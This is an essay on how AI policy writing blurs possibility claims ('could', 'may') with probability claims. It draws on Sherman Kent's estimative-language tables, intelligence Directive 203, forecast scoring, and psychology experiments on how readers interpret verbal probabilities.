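# Possibility and probability claims in AI policy writing

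## What is the difference between saying AI could do something and saying it will?

Writing about artificial intelligence (AI) policy is mostly about the future, and it mixes two kinds of statement. A *possibility claim* is a statement that nothing known rules something out, with no indication of how likely it is. A *probability claim* is a statement of how likely something is, given as a number or as a word with a fixed numerical range. Ministers, companies, researchers and journalists make both, often in the same paragraph, and readers can easily miss the words that mark the difference ("could", "may", "might", "will").

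"AI will transform hospitals" is a prediction that gives the change a probability at or near 100%. With a deadline of 2040 and an agreed meaning of "transform", it would be wrong if hospitals in 2040 ran much as they do now. "AI could transform hospitals" means only that the change is possible, so it can be true even if hospitals never change. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the change was already impossible when the claim was made, and nobody could realistically show that for a claim this broad.

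Writers often use "could" honestly, because they don't know how likely an outcome is. But someone deciding whether to spend money on hospital AI needs to know that probability, which "could" doesn't provide.

### Four readings of "could"

Part of the trouble is that "could" has several meanings. Sometimes it describes an ability. "Copilot could summarise that email chain for you" means that Microsoft's office assistant is able to do this, which you can check by giving it the emails. The claim can be true even if nobody ever asks Copilot for the summary.

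Sometimes "could" means only that, for all we know, something may happen. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating the risks of the most capable AI models, opens with a list of such claims, including that these models could "destabilize economic, political, or informational systems". Nobody can run a test of that claim. Another item on the list, that AI could enable malicious people to design biological weapons beyond their present reach, is ambiguous. It might mean that a model can give that help today, which a laboratory can check, or that a later model may, which is a judgement about the future.

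A third use is a *conditional claim*, which states what follows if some condition holds and leaves open how likely the condition is. In October 2025 the UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* described a trial of Copilot with more than 30,000 health service workers, and reported that, with a full roll-out, the tool "could save up to 400,000 hours" of staff time each month. That estimate applies only if the full roll-out happens. Writers tend to drop such conditions. The government wrote that any money saved "would be spent" on patient care, but in *AI could save millions of hours and transform patient care*, National Health Executive's trade-press account of the same trial, the savings "will be reinvested". *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, calls this "foreshortening the conditional", in which a merely possible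 "if" in the first half of a sentence turns into something inevitable by the second half. One of its examples is the argument that if machines come to act more and more on their own, we need to adjust our criminal codes to hold them responsible, which infers a present need from a development that is only hypothetical.

The same NHS sentence shows the last reading, in which "could" marks the top of a range. "Up to 400,000 hours" is a strange ceiling, because the government also put the average saving at 43 minutes per person per day, or about 14 hours over a month of twenty working days. At that rate, 28,000 people, roughly the number in the trial, would save 400,000 hours. In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced licences for 505,000 staff and cited the same trial as evidence that a full roll-out "could save millions of hours" a month.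 That fits the 43 minutes better, since 505,000 people saving 14 hours each comes to about 7 million. The ceiling rose at least fivefold on the evidence of one trial, though "could" was the right verb for both figures.

Readers can usually tell from context whether "could" expresses ability or doubt, but a word count can't distinguish the two. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), a study of whether language models' reasoning stands up to scrutiny, measured hedging by counting words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could". The paper notes that its count includes both senses of "could", so it gives only an upper limit on how much real hedging there is.

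### What follows from a possibility

The second reading, which philosophers call epistemic possibility, matters most for forecasts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* defines something as epistemically possible if a given body of information does not rule it out. A claim that something is possible therefore depends on whose information counts. Suppose a minister says that AI could be reading every patient's notes in a certain hospital by spring, but the hospital's records manager knows that the notes are on paper in a basement. Philosophers disagree about whether the minister said something false. Some go by the speaker's information alone, others add the listener's or that of a relevant community, and relativists go by the information of whoever is assessing the claim. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a ship's mate who misreads an old log and concludes that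 a wreck may lie in a certain bay. A careful reading of the log would have put the wreck thirty miles south. Nobody knew that at the time, yet the mate's "it's possible" seems false. If that is right, failing to check the available evidence is not enough to make an author's "could" true.

Saying that something could happen also rules out very little, because nearly every event that people argue about might happen and might not. For example, "AI might shorten waiting lists" is compatible with "AI might not shorten waiting lists." The probabilities of the two outcomes, however, must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering the other. Two people who give different probabilities for the same event therefore disagree.

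Two outcomes can each be possible without being possible together. If a nurse saves 43 minutes, that time could go to patients, or it could let the hospital employ fewer nurses. The same 43 minutes can't do both, so a document that lists both benefits overstates what is achievable. Probabilities at least put bounds on the combination. If A has a chance of 0.7 and B of 0.6, the chance of both is at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3 and at most 0.6. When a probability is conditional, it has to be multiplied by the probability of the condition to give the chance of both. If a full roll-out has a 30% chance, and the savings have a 90% chance given a full roll-out, the chance of getting both is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. A reader who remembers only the 90% figure will greatly overestimate that chance.

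In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) uses the term "mere possibility argument" for reasoning of the form "A can lead to B, B is bad, so don't do A". He points out that people can construct an unlimited number of these arguments, since almost any action could set off a quarrel that ends in a war. One of his tests for such an argument is to look for an opposite possibility that is just as plausible. For example, brain implants could be used to control people's behaviour, but they could also give disabled people back the control of their limbs. If the two possibilities are equally plausible and equally important, the first is no reason to avoid implants.

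One objection to separating possibility from probability this sharply comes from a view, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a thing is possible only if its probability reaches some threshold x. "AI could transform hospitals" would then contain a probability, "at least x". The objection seems fair, but it doesn't help the reader much, because no one who writes "could" states x. The philosophers Dougherty and Rysiew hold instead that nearly everything is possible, so merely mentioning a possibility suggests the speaker has some good reason for taking it seriously. That would explain why readers infer more from "could" than its literal content, an effect that experiments have since measured. Their view also fits an old complaint about defining probability by counting "equally possible" cases, which is that possibility does not come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia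 of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) records this complaint. If it is right, "a very real possibility" is a probability claim without a number. Sherman Kent, the American intelligence analyst, wanted "possible" to carry no odds at all for much the same reason.

A claim that has not been ruled out may still be far from likely. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026), which applies modal logic to risk management, uses separate symbols for a claim that the evidence has not ruled out and a claim that an institution endorses, and calls the space between them the "hesitation gap". Many statements about AI fall in this gap. Their writers have shown that the claim is not ruled out, but a reader may well take it as endorsed.

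### How likely is likely enough

A policymaker has a reason to care about all this which has nothing to do with tidy language. Suppose a government can buy a safeguard against some AI-enabled disaster, say an attack that brings down the payment system. The safeguard costs C. The disaster would cost L, and the safeguard prevents a share r of that loss. Let p be the probability of the disaster. Doing nothing then costs pL on average. Buying the safeguard costs C for certain, plus the part of the loss that still gets through, p(1 − r)L. Buying is the cheaper choice when

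C + p(1 − r)L < pL, which rearranges to p > C / (rL).

With C = 2 billion, r = 0.5 and L = 400 billion, the threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 400) = 0.01, or 1%. If the chance of the attack is 5%, the safeguard averts 10 billion of expected loss for 2 billion, and the government should buy it. If the chance is 0.1%, it averts only 0.2 billion for the same price, and the government should spend the money elsewhere. The claim "AI could bring down the payment system" is true in both cases, so it isn't enough to decide whether to buy the safeguard.

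The formula also shows when a possibility alone is enough to justify a precaution. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he loses nothing by not pulling the trigger, so the threshold is practically zero and the warning is enough. But most AI policies cost money or delay something useful, so the size of p matters.

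This simple formula treats costs and losses as if they fell on the same people, although the taxpayers or firms who pay C may not be the ones who would suffer L. It also treats a loss of 400 billion as 200 times as bad as a cost of 2 billion. That is doubtful when the loss can't be undone, because a country can't rely on repeated tries to average it out. Finally, r is usually a guess, and the threshold depends heavily on it. If the safeguard turns out to stop only 5% of the damage, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%.

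For a new technology, p may be little more than an opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three things people mean by probability: how strongly the evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is, and a physical tendency like that of a radium atom to decay. Only the first two are really available for AI and payment systems. The estimate is less firm as a result, but it is still useful because the decision depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. In the example, a range of 3% to 10% is enough to settle the question, while a range of 0.2% to 5% leaves it open and shows that a better estimate is worth getting. *Dark Speculation* proposes first imagining a disaster in detail, then assigning losses and probabilities to it. The first step produces "could" sentences, which the formula can't use until the second step is done.

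### Why nobody can score a "could"

Another advantage of probability claims is that other people can check them. One standard way is to measure *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 200 different events a 30% chance, about 60 of them should occur. If 90 do, the real rate was 45%, and the forecasts were 15 percentage points too low.

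The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The American meteorologist Brier introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain". He scored ten real forecasts, for days on which it rained three times out of ten, and they got 0.095 on today's scale (0.19 on his). Someone with no skill who said "30%" every day would have got 0.21 (0.42 on his). Brier also compared 85 forecasts with what happened and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. This is poor calibration,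 which the forecasters could work to correct once they had seen the figures.

The claim "AI could transform hospitals by 2035" cannot be scored because it gives no probability. If hospitals have not changed by 2035, a forecast of 2% would score 0.0004, which is excellent, while a forecast of 90% would score 0.81, which is very poor. "Could" is compatible with both. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting*, the psychologist Tetlock (2015) thinks that pundits survive by making dramatic claims without conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so they only appear to take a risk. His forecasting tournaments require people to give explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes by a set date.

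It takes a series of probability forecasts to tell bad luck from bad judgement, so it is a mistake to judge them one at a time. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a prediction market that put a 75% chance on the US Supreme Court striking down President Obama's health care law. When the court upheld the law, a *New York Times* journalist declared the forecast wrong, although the market had left a 25% chance of that outcome. The market's Brier score for the day was 0.56, which is bad, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 75% will get that score one time in four.

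In a short dialogue, Hansson shows how a speaker can replace an untestable claim with a testable one. One friend warns another that cigarettes can kill. The smoker answers that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk, and nobody can give up everything. The friend then drops the "can" and says that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking, a figure that death records can support or contradict.

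## How have intelligence agencies separated the possible from the probable?

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies sent senior officials an assessment of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow three years before. The agencies admitted that they couldn't tell which course the Kremlin would choose, but wrote that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". The paper was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by all the agencies. A staff office drafted it, about twenty specialists worked on it, the Board of National Estimates oversaw the text, and a committee under the Director of Central Intelligence approved it.

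A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board, what odds the board had in mind. In his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members. One had been thinking of 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

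The disagreement within the board disturbed Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The Yugoslav paper was the twenty-ninth in a series that had begun about five months earlier, and he wondered whether the board had been agreeing on words all that time without agreeing on what they meant. A member who put the chance of an invasion at 20% and one who put it at 80% could both approve the sentence, because "serious possibility" fit both estimates. No invasion came, but a single outcome can't show whose odds were best.

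### Kent's rule and his table

Kent worked out a remedy with Max Foster, a lawyer on the board. They classed some things as certain (Stalin was in charge in Moscow) and some as impossible (Yugoslavia was not going to break off along its borders and vanish). Everything else was possible, and for some of it the evidence justified giving odds. In Kent's example, any of ten horses might win a race, even one with three legs, although the odds against that one are overwhelming. But analysts who study secretive governments often lack the evidence to give odds, and can then honestly report only that an event is neither certain nor impossible.

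Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only when a matter was important and they had no basis for giving odds. Readers would take the word as a cue to make contingency plans. He ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility", "distinct possibility" and "barely possible" because the modifier hints at odds that the writer hasn't stated. He accepted "conceivable", "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps" as synonyms, but analysts weren't to modify those either, so "might well" and "could well" were also ruled out. Under these rules, a minister who read "AI could bring down the payment system" would understand that the writer thinks the danger is important and has no basis for giving odds.

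Kent's use of "possible" as a warning is more informative than "nothing rules it out", but he saw that readers would stop treating the word as a warning if analysts kept reporting trivial possibilities. He also knew that in ordinary speech "possible" often means a low probability, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20%. His own list left an ambiguity, which he acknowledged in a footnote: "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar may mean only that they have the capability, even when there is no evidence that they are using it. He thought this use of "could" was close but not identical to "possible", and kept the words as synonyms because they had been used that way for years.

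For events whose odds analysts could estimate, Kent wanted a table matching phrases to numbers. His first attempt started with eleven phrases and gave each a number. The steps were finer than the evidence supported, and he thought readers wouldn't notice the precision anyway. His second attempt started with the numbers and had five steps.

| Phrase | Chance that the event happens | Range |
|---|---|---|
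| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent meant the ranges to be approximate, and they leave gaps, so an analyst who put the odds at 15% had no phrase to use. In a note to readers, Kent explained "unlikely", one of his synonyms for "probably not", as about one chance in four, slightly below the 30% in the table.

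Kent had more trouble with important events in the "probably not" row. A 30% chance of something grave is highly significant, but a reader who sees "improbable" will probably dismiss it. He had no better word to offer and advised writers to explain the point in a few more words. He also objected to stacking expressions of probability. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%, which is odds below 3 to 2 when the writer meant 3 to 1. Writers add "we believe" out of modesty and don't intend the multiplication, so Kent would have counted only "likely".

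### The poets

Kent disparagingly called the colleagues who resisted him "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One of the poets accused him of using artificial definitions, like a sociologist, to give language "a bogus precision". The poets wanted to keep writing that Khrushchev "may well" have had something in the back of his mind, because without "well" the sentence lost some of its flavour. Kent replied that the flavour was one of odds, and that the writer had too little evidence for "probably" and was using "may well" to suggest odds without stating them.

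The poets argued more convincingly that there were probably as many poets reading estimates as writing them, and that these readers would miss the exact meaning a mathematician had worked to convey. Kent granted this, writing, "I realize the truth in the above; I am not reconciled; I deplore it." It is a good objection to relying on a table that readers haven't seen. But it doesn't justify "may well", because a reader who misses the exact meaning of "probable" is no better able to guess what odds a poet had in mind.

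In practice, Kent compromised further. Some people had wanted the table printed inside the back cover of every estimate, but Foster soon left, and Kent stopped trying to get an agreed vocabulary. He admitted that using only the words in the table would restrict the prose intolerably, so he accepted synonyms such as "likely" and "we doubt". No one at drafting level could tell the Director that a revision he had just written broke the rules. Other branches of intelligence had their own scales. Photo-interpreters wrote "possible" when the evidence made one use of a building more likely than any other they had considered, which Kent would have called "probable".

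Officials also demanded estimates that nobody could make. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. The office put warnings in the text around the tables. In case the pages were separated, it also printed a notice in red across the tables, stating that the figures rested on assumptions and that nobody should use them without the cautionary text. The notice guarded against the vanishing "if" that Nordmann complained of.

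### What insiders thought the words meant

Kent's evidence that colleagues used the same words for different odds covered only one phrase and one board. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a number of chances out of 100, in steps of ten, or marked it "Not Applicable". The policy officers had a shorter list. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers were within ten points of the most common answer and fewer than 20% of respondents declined to give a number.

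| Expression | Analysts' commonest answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Policy officers' commonest answer | Policy officers within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 90 | 94% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% | 70 | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 20 | 79% |
| May | 50 | 73% | not asked | not asked |
| Might | 50 | 66% | 50 | 59% |
| Could | 50 | 60% | 50 | 56% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 50 | 51% |
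| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% | 70 | 55% |

Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. The words for high and low odds mostly passed, and "may" narrowly passed among the analysts. "Might", "could" and "possibly" failed. The analysts' answers for "serious possibility" clustered around two separate values, so thirteen years after the Yugoslav estimate, the people who wrote such estimates still hadn't agreed on what the phrase meant.

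Kent wanted "may", "might", "could" and "possibly" to imply no numerical probability, but fewer than one respondent in five refused to give a number, and the most common answer for each word was 50 percent. That figure includes both people who understood an even chance and people who understood "anything at all", because Wark recorded a range as its midpoint. Wark would have recorded Kent's own answer for "possible", 10 to 90, as 50. The spread of answers is a firmer result. Only about half the answers for "possibly" were within ten points of 50, and the answers ranged from about 10 to 80.

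Wark also tested the poets' "may well", in a sentence from a real document about French military plans. Only 43% of analysts came within ten points of the most common answer, and the answers again had two peaks. The result supports Kent, although Wark admitted that some test sentences were long and confusing, and this sentence was one of the worst. He ran the survey informally and thought many people who disliked putting numbers on words had probably not replied, which would make the group look keener on numbers than it was.

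Even when a word passed, policy officers tended to assign it a lower probability than analysts did. Analysts usually took "highly likely" to mean 90 percent, while policy officers usually took it to mean 80 percent.

### Marking the estimates

Abbot Smith, who helped to produce the national estimates, often lectured to trainees, and someone always asked him how accurate the estimates had been. Smith (1969), in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, explained that he had once tried to calculate a score and found it impossible. There were by then some 1,200 to 1,500 estimates, containing at least 25,000 judgements. Most of the judgements were too easy to be worth counting, and many were conditional on events that never took place.

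Judgements that something was "possible" were also hard to score. If the event happened, Smith would score the judgement as correct, though he wasn't sure it always deserved the credit, because so many things are possible. If the event didn't happen, the judgement still wasn't wrong, so an analyst who wrote nothing but "possible" would almost never be marked incorrect. Smith did think that mentioning a possibility amounted to judging it worth bearing in mind, which is close to what the philosophers Dougherty and Rysiew say about ordinary speech.

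The estimates of the Soviet hydrogen bomb show how little a judgement of possibility settles. In March 1953 the estimators wrote that a test was possible by mid-1955, and on 18 August they wrote that one might come at any time. The Soviet Union had carried out the test six days earlier. When a senator later accused the agencies of failing to predict the bomb, Smith could only answer that their performance was good or bad depending on how one looked at it.

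Smith was prouder of the estimates about satellites. In December 1955 the estimators wrote that the Soviet Union could put one into orbit by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could do so by the end of that year. Sputnik went up in October. These were claims about what Soviet engineers could do, and the launch confirmed them. Without a launch, nobody could have said whether the engineers lacked the ability or the government had chosen not to use it.

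Careful qualification did not protect the estimators from blame. In September 1962, weeks before the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, they discussed at length whether Moscow would put them there, and never even wrote that it "probably" would not. Robert Kennedy remembered the paper as advising the president "without reservation" that it would not happen. Smith conceded that the paper as a whole gave that impression. He thought the estimators had wanted to convey that the missiles were unlikely but that the matter was serious enough for the government to prepare for them anyway. A scorer would still have marked that forecast wrong, but it would have given the president both the odds and a reason to act despite them, neither of which the word "possible" provides.

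### Percentages on trial

Kent's keenest followers were in the military. When General Daniel Graham, who had worked for Kent, led the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), it printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. In January 1976 the DIA also began trying percentages. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the trial mainly to Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defence, who had complained repeatedly about vague language such as "hostilities possibly will". General Samuel Wilson, who took over the DIA that May, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could do better too.

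In selected reports, analysts gave each judgement a percentage for the chance that it was right, and a letter (A, B or C) for their confidence in the sources. The DIA then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and said they increased their trust in the reports, but respondents showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the DIA dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all the major judgements in its short notices. It continued this until at least August 1977, and probably for another two years in some form.

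Because 622 of the 750 readers did not respond, the survey doesn't show that the readership as a whole wanted numbers. It also measured readers' trust in the percentages but not the accuracy of the percentages. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote the notices, told Marchio that the agency had not consistently tracked the accuracy of its judgements. Without a consistent record, nobody could check how well calibrated the percentages were.

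Marchio found no definitive explanation for why the practice ended. He gives most weight to the departure of its backers, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Demand outside the Pentagon was also weak. A 1977 study based on 97 interviews found that producers and users of intelligence were content with "probably" and "likely", even though these words "admittedly do not convey the same meaning to all readers". Some analysts in the trial had worried that a percentage would make a hunch look more exact than it was. In the early 1980s, an official who circulated Kent's article remarked that the poets, Kent's name for those who resisted stating precise odds, seemed to be on top again.

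### Directive 203

The agencies returned to the problem after wrongly judging, in an estimate of October 2002, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2005 a commission on that failure called for routine ways of quantifying uncertainty. Soon afterwards the National Intelligence Council, the body now responsible for national estimates, began adding a box that explained its vocabulary. The council used "might" as Kent had used "possible", for cases where analysts could not assess the likelihood, usually because information was missing or sketchy. For unlikely events with consequences serious enough to mention, it used phrases such as "we cannot rule out". Readers who had studied the box could therefore tell unknown odds from low odds with high stakes, which an ordinary "could" does not distinguish.

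In January 2015 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, made one likelihood scale binding on all of them. Its *Analytic Standards*, better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to use one of the scale's sets of terms when they express a likelihood.

| Terms | Alternative terms | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
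| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets of terms in one product, and those who do must add a note that the terms mean the same thing. This scale gives every word a range and no central figure, as the British scale does and Kent's table did not. The ranges cover every probability from 1% to 99%, though exactly 20% falls in two of them. Kent's problem with the 30% chance remains and is arguably worse, because "unlikely" now extends to 45%. Even a chance in the lowest range can justify action, since the threshold for buying the payment-system safeguard is 1% and a judgment of "almost no chance" is therefore usually enough reason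 for the government to buy it.

ODNI also separates likelihood, the chance that an event will happen, from confidence, which is how far analysts trust the basis of their judgement. That basis includes the quality of the sources, the logic and the analysts' understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. A hurried reader may take "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is *very* unlikely, when "high confidence" refers only to the basis for the judgement.

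Likelihood and confidence are harder to keep apart than the rule against combining them in one sentence suggests. A National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024 gives two made-up examples. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and then, in a new sentence, that the agency has moderate confidence in this judgement. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and then admit low confidence, because an analyst with poor evidence isn't entitled to be almost certain. The rule dates from 2013, when a senior official issued guidance after complaints from important readers. According to the paper, agencies were still producing new guidance in December 2018, and the confusion had not ended.

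ODNI neither defines nor bans "could", "may", "might" or "possible", and none of them appears in the directive's table. The rule covers "expressions of likelihood or probability", so an analyst could argue that it does not apply to "could" on its own. But ODNI also tells analysts in the directive to address the likelihood and timing of an outcome and not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. An analyst who writes only that something "could" happen in a major judgement does not meet that standard. ODNI itself uses "could" in its everyday sense when it asks analysts to consider alternatives where "low probability events could produce high-impact results".

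Kent and the National Intelligence Council both had a word for an important event whose odds nobody could estimate. Directive 203 has no equivalent, so an analyst assessing such an event must either choose a probability band anyway or explain the difficulty in a sentence or two.

### Changes since 2015

ODNI has amended the directive at least twice, to strengthen the ombudsman who handles complaints about biased analysis and to require annual training in the standards. The amended text keeps the seven bands. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no replacement. ODNI's list of the same name still includes the directive, number 203, with a notice that all the agencies' policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

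Congress has concentrated on training. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) proposed that analysts' annual training cover how to avoid political bias. That December, Congress passed an intelligence law with a section on training in analytic standards (U.S. Congress, 2025). The committee's bill for the following year, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also has a section on analytic standards.

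It is less clear how much analysts use the scale. In The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments says that "a tiny percentage" used the Directive 203 framework. This is one person's impression, and a slightly odd one, since the same analyst reports that colleagues often write "likely" and "unlikely", which are both terms in the framework. Presumably they use the words without thinking about the bands. The former analyst argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points and would replace the seven bands with four, including "possible" at 30 to 50%. A reader who had learned Kent's rule would take "possible" to mean that the analyst could not give any odds.

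## What chance do readers hear in "could", "may" and "possible"?

Few readers of policy documents know Kent's rule that "possible" implies no particular odds, so most supply their own, as the officials in Wark's survey did. Psychologists have since run many experiments on how members of the public interpret such words in statements about batteries, jeans, medicines and sea levels. None of these subjects is AI, so applying the results to AI policy assumes that people read "could" in much the same way whatever the subject.

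### How far readers disagree

In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski described an online quiz that more than 5,000 people had taken. Each person saw ten pairs of phrases and picked the phrase in each pair that conveyed the higher probability, then gave each of 19 phrases a probability from 0 to 100%. The dataset, *CAPphrase* (2026), holds over 150,000 judgements. The largest open dataset Kucharski had previously found covered just over a hundred people.

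When the quiz paired "could happen" with "might happen", people split almost evenly over which was more likely. So if a writer uses "might" to mean something less likely than "could", about half of readers will take it the other way round. People did agree about the ends of the scale, where nobody thought "almost no chance" was more likely than "will happen".

Answers varied most for "realistic possibility". British intelligence analysts officially define it as a 40–50% chance, but headlines regularly use it without that definition. The phrase has the same structure as "serious possibility", which divided Kent's board.

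The quiz takers were volunteers, and people who enjoy a probability quiz may be more careful with these words than most. More than half of the answers were multiples of ten, and one person in five rounded every answer, so a gap between 40% and 50% may mean very little. But nationality and age explain hardly any of the disagreement. Americans' estimates were only about 1.03 times as high as Britons' for the same phrase.

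### Two kinds of reader for "possible"

Psychologists call a word or phrase that expresses likelihood a *verbal probability*. In 1990, Mosteller and Youtz pooled 20 studies of how people turn such expressions into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that the studies broadly agreed about most of the 52 expressions, but that answers for "possible" clustered near zero and near 50%, with an average of about 37%.

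Other averages are higher. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and machines express doubt, gives 42%, with a range from 17% to 89%. A cluster near zero would fall outside that range, so the two summaries can't have been calculated in quite the same way. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) asked 43 Norwegian psychology students what a speaker has in mind when saying it is possible that a laptop battery will last three hours. Their answers averaged 53%.

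None of these averages is a good guide to a particular reader. If half the audience hears 5% and the other half hears 50%, the average is 27.5%, which nobody heard. I don't know what the two clusters mean, but they fit two ordinary uses of "possible". Some people seem to take it as "you can't rule it out" and answer with a tiny number, while others take it as "it may go either way" and answer 50%.

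The subject also affects how people read these words. Ulmer and colleagues report that people read "possible" as a higher chance when a doctor uses it of deafness than of insomnia, even when the two conditions are equally common. Part of the reason is that doctors soften bad news. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes doctors who say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often see through this. A reader who has learned to assume a higher chance than a doctor's "possibly" suggests may do the same when an official says that an AI disaster is "possible", although the official may have meant only that nobody can rule it out.

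### The top of the range

The claims discussed so far are about whether a single event will happen. Many claims about AI are instead about amounts, such as hours saved or jobs lost, and in these "can", "could" and "possible" have a different function.

Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people ranges of outcomes, such as laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, with most near the middle and only 5 to 10% reaching 3.5 hours. When asked to write natural sentences with "will" or "can", people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5. They followed the same pattern for good and bad outcomes.

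That is a reasonable way to talk, since some batteries do last 3.5 hours, but listeners haven't seen the test results. In a further experiment, Teigen and Filkuková found that people took statements about what "can" happen to describe probable outcomes. They call this a communication paradox, because speakers mostly use "can" for outcomes so extreme that they are unlikely.

"Possible" works the same way. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon gave 50 people charts for batteries, a diet and shrinking jeans, and asked them to complete sentences such as "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours". Between 73% and 77% chose the highest value on the chart. For "certain", 76% to 80% chose the lowest. In what psychologists call the *extremity effect*, people use some words for the largest or smallest outcome in a range, which is rarely the most likely one.

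The way speakers use "possible" and the way listeners understand it can together exaggerate a chance, even when nobody lies. A speaker picks 3.5 hours from the chart, which one battery in ten or twenty achieves, and says it is "possible". A listener who gives "possible" its usual value of about 50% then believes the chance is five to ten times higher than it is.

When speakers say what is possible, they don't always name the highest number. In an experiment on flat rents, people talking to a landlord named the highest rent as possible, and people talking to a would-be tenant named the lowest. They chose the end of the range that the listener would care about. Two people with the same forecast of AI's effect on a hospital's budget could therefore make "could" claims that sound opposite, one to the finance director and one to the nurses' union, and both would be using the word normally.

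In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkuková (2014) asked people in the role of listeners to infer the whole range of outcomes from a statement about one outcome. The listeners were partly aware that speakers tend to name the top of the range.

### Eighteen inches of sea

People might take more care over a subject that matters more than batteries. Juanchich and Sirota tested this with climate projections in *How much will the sea level rise?* (2017). Their chart showed the sea rising 10, 12, 14, 16 or 18 inches by 2100 in 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of projections, respectively. People completed the sentence "It is possible that the sea will rise ... inches" and then estimated the chance of that rise as a number.

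Researchers sometimes summarize the result by saying that people call a 10% outcome possible and then rate it at 50%. This simplifies the full figures, which come from two of the four experiments, with about 30 people in each group that saw the word "possible" without a number beside it.

| | Chose a value at or beyond either end of the range | Average share of projections showing the chosen value | Average chance people gave it |
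|---|---|---|---|
| Americans recruited online | 47% | 25% | 58% |
| Psychology students in London | 64% | 16% | 49% |

Roughly half to two-thirds of people picked a rare outcome, some of them at the low end, and the others chose something more typical. But people still overestimated the chance of the outcome they had picked, giving figures that were on average two to three times too high, even though everyone could read the correct one from the chart.

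How strongly people believed in climate change made no difference to which rise they chose. So a policy writer who says what "could" happen can pick the top of the range through ordinary habits of speech, with no wish to alarm anybody. In the first of the two experiments, though, people with stronger beliefs went on to overrate the chance of their chosen rise by more.

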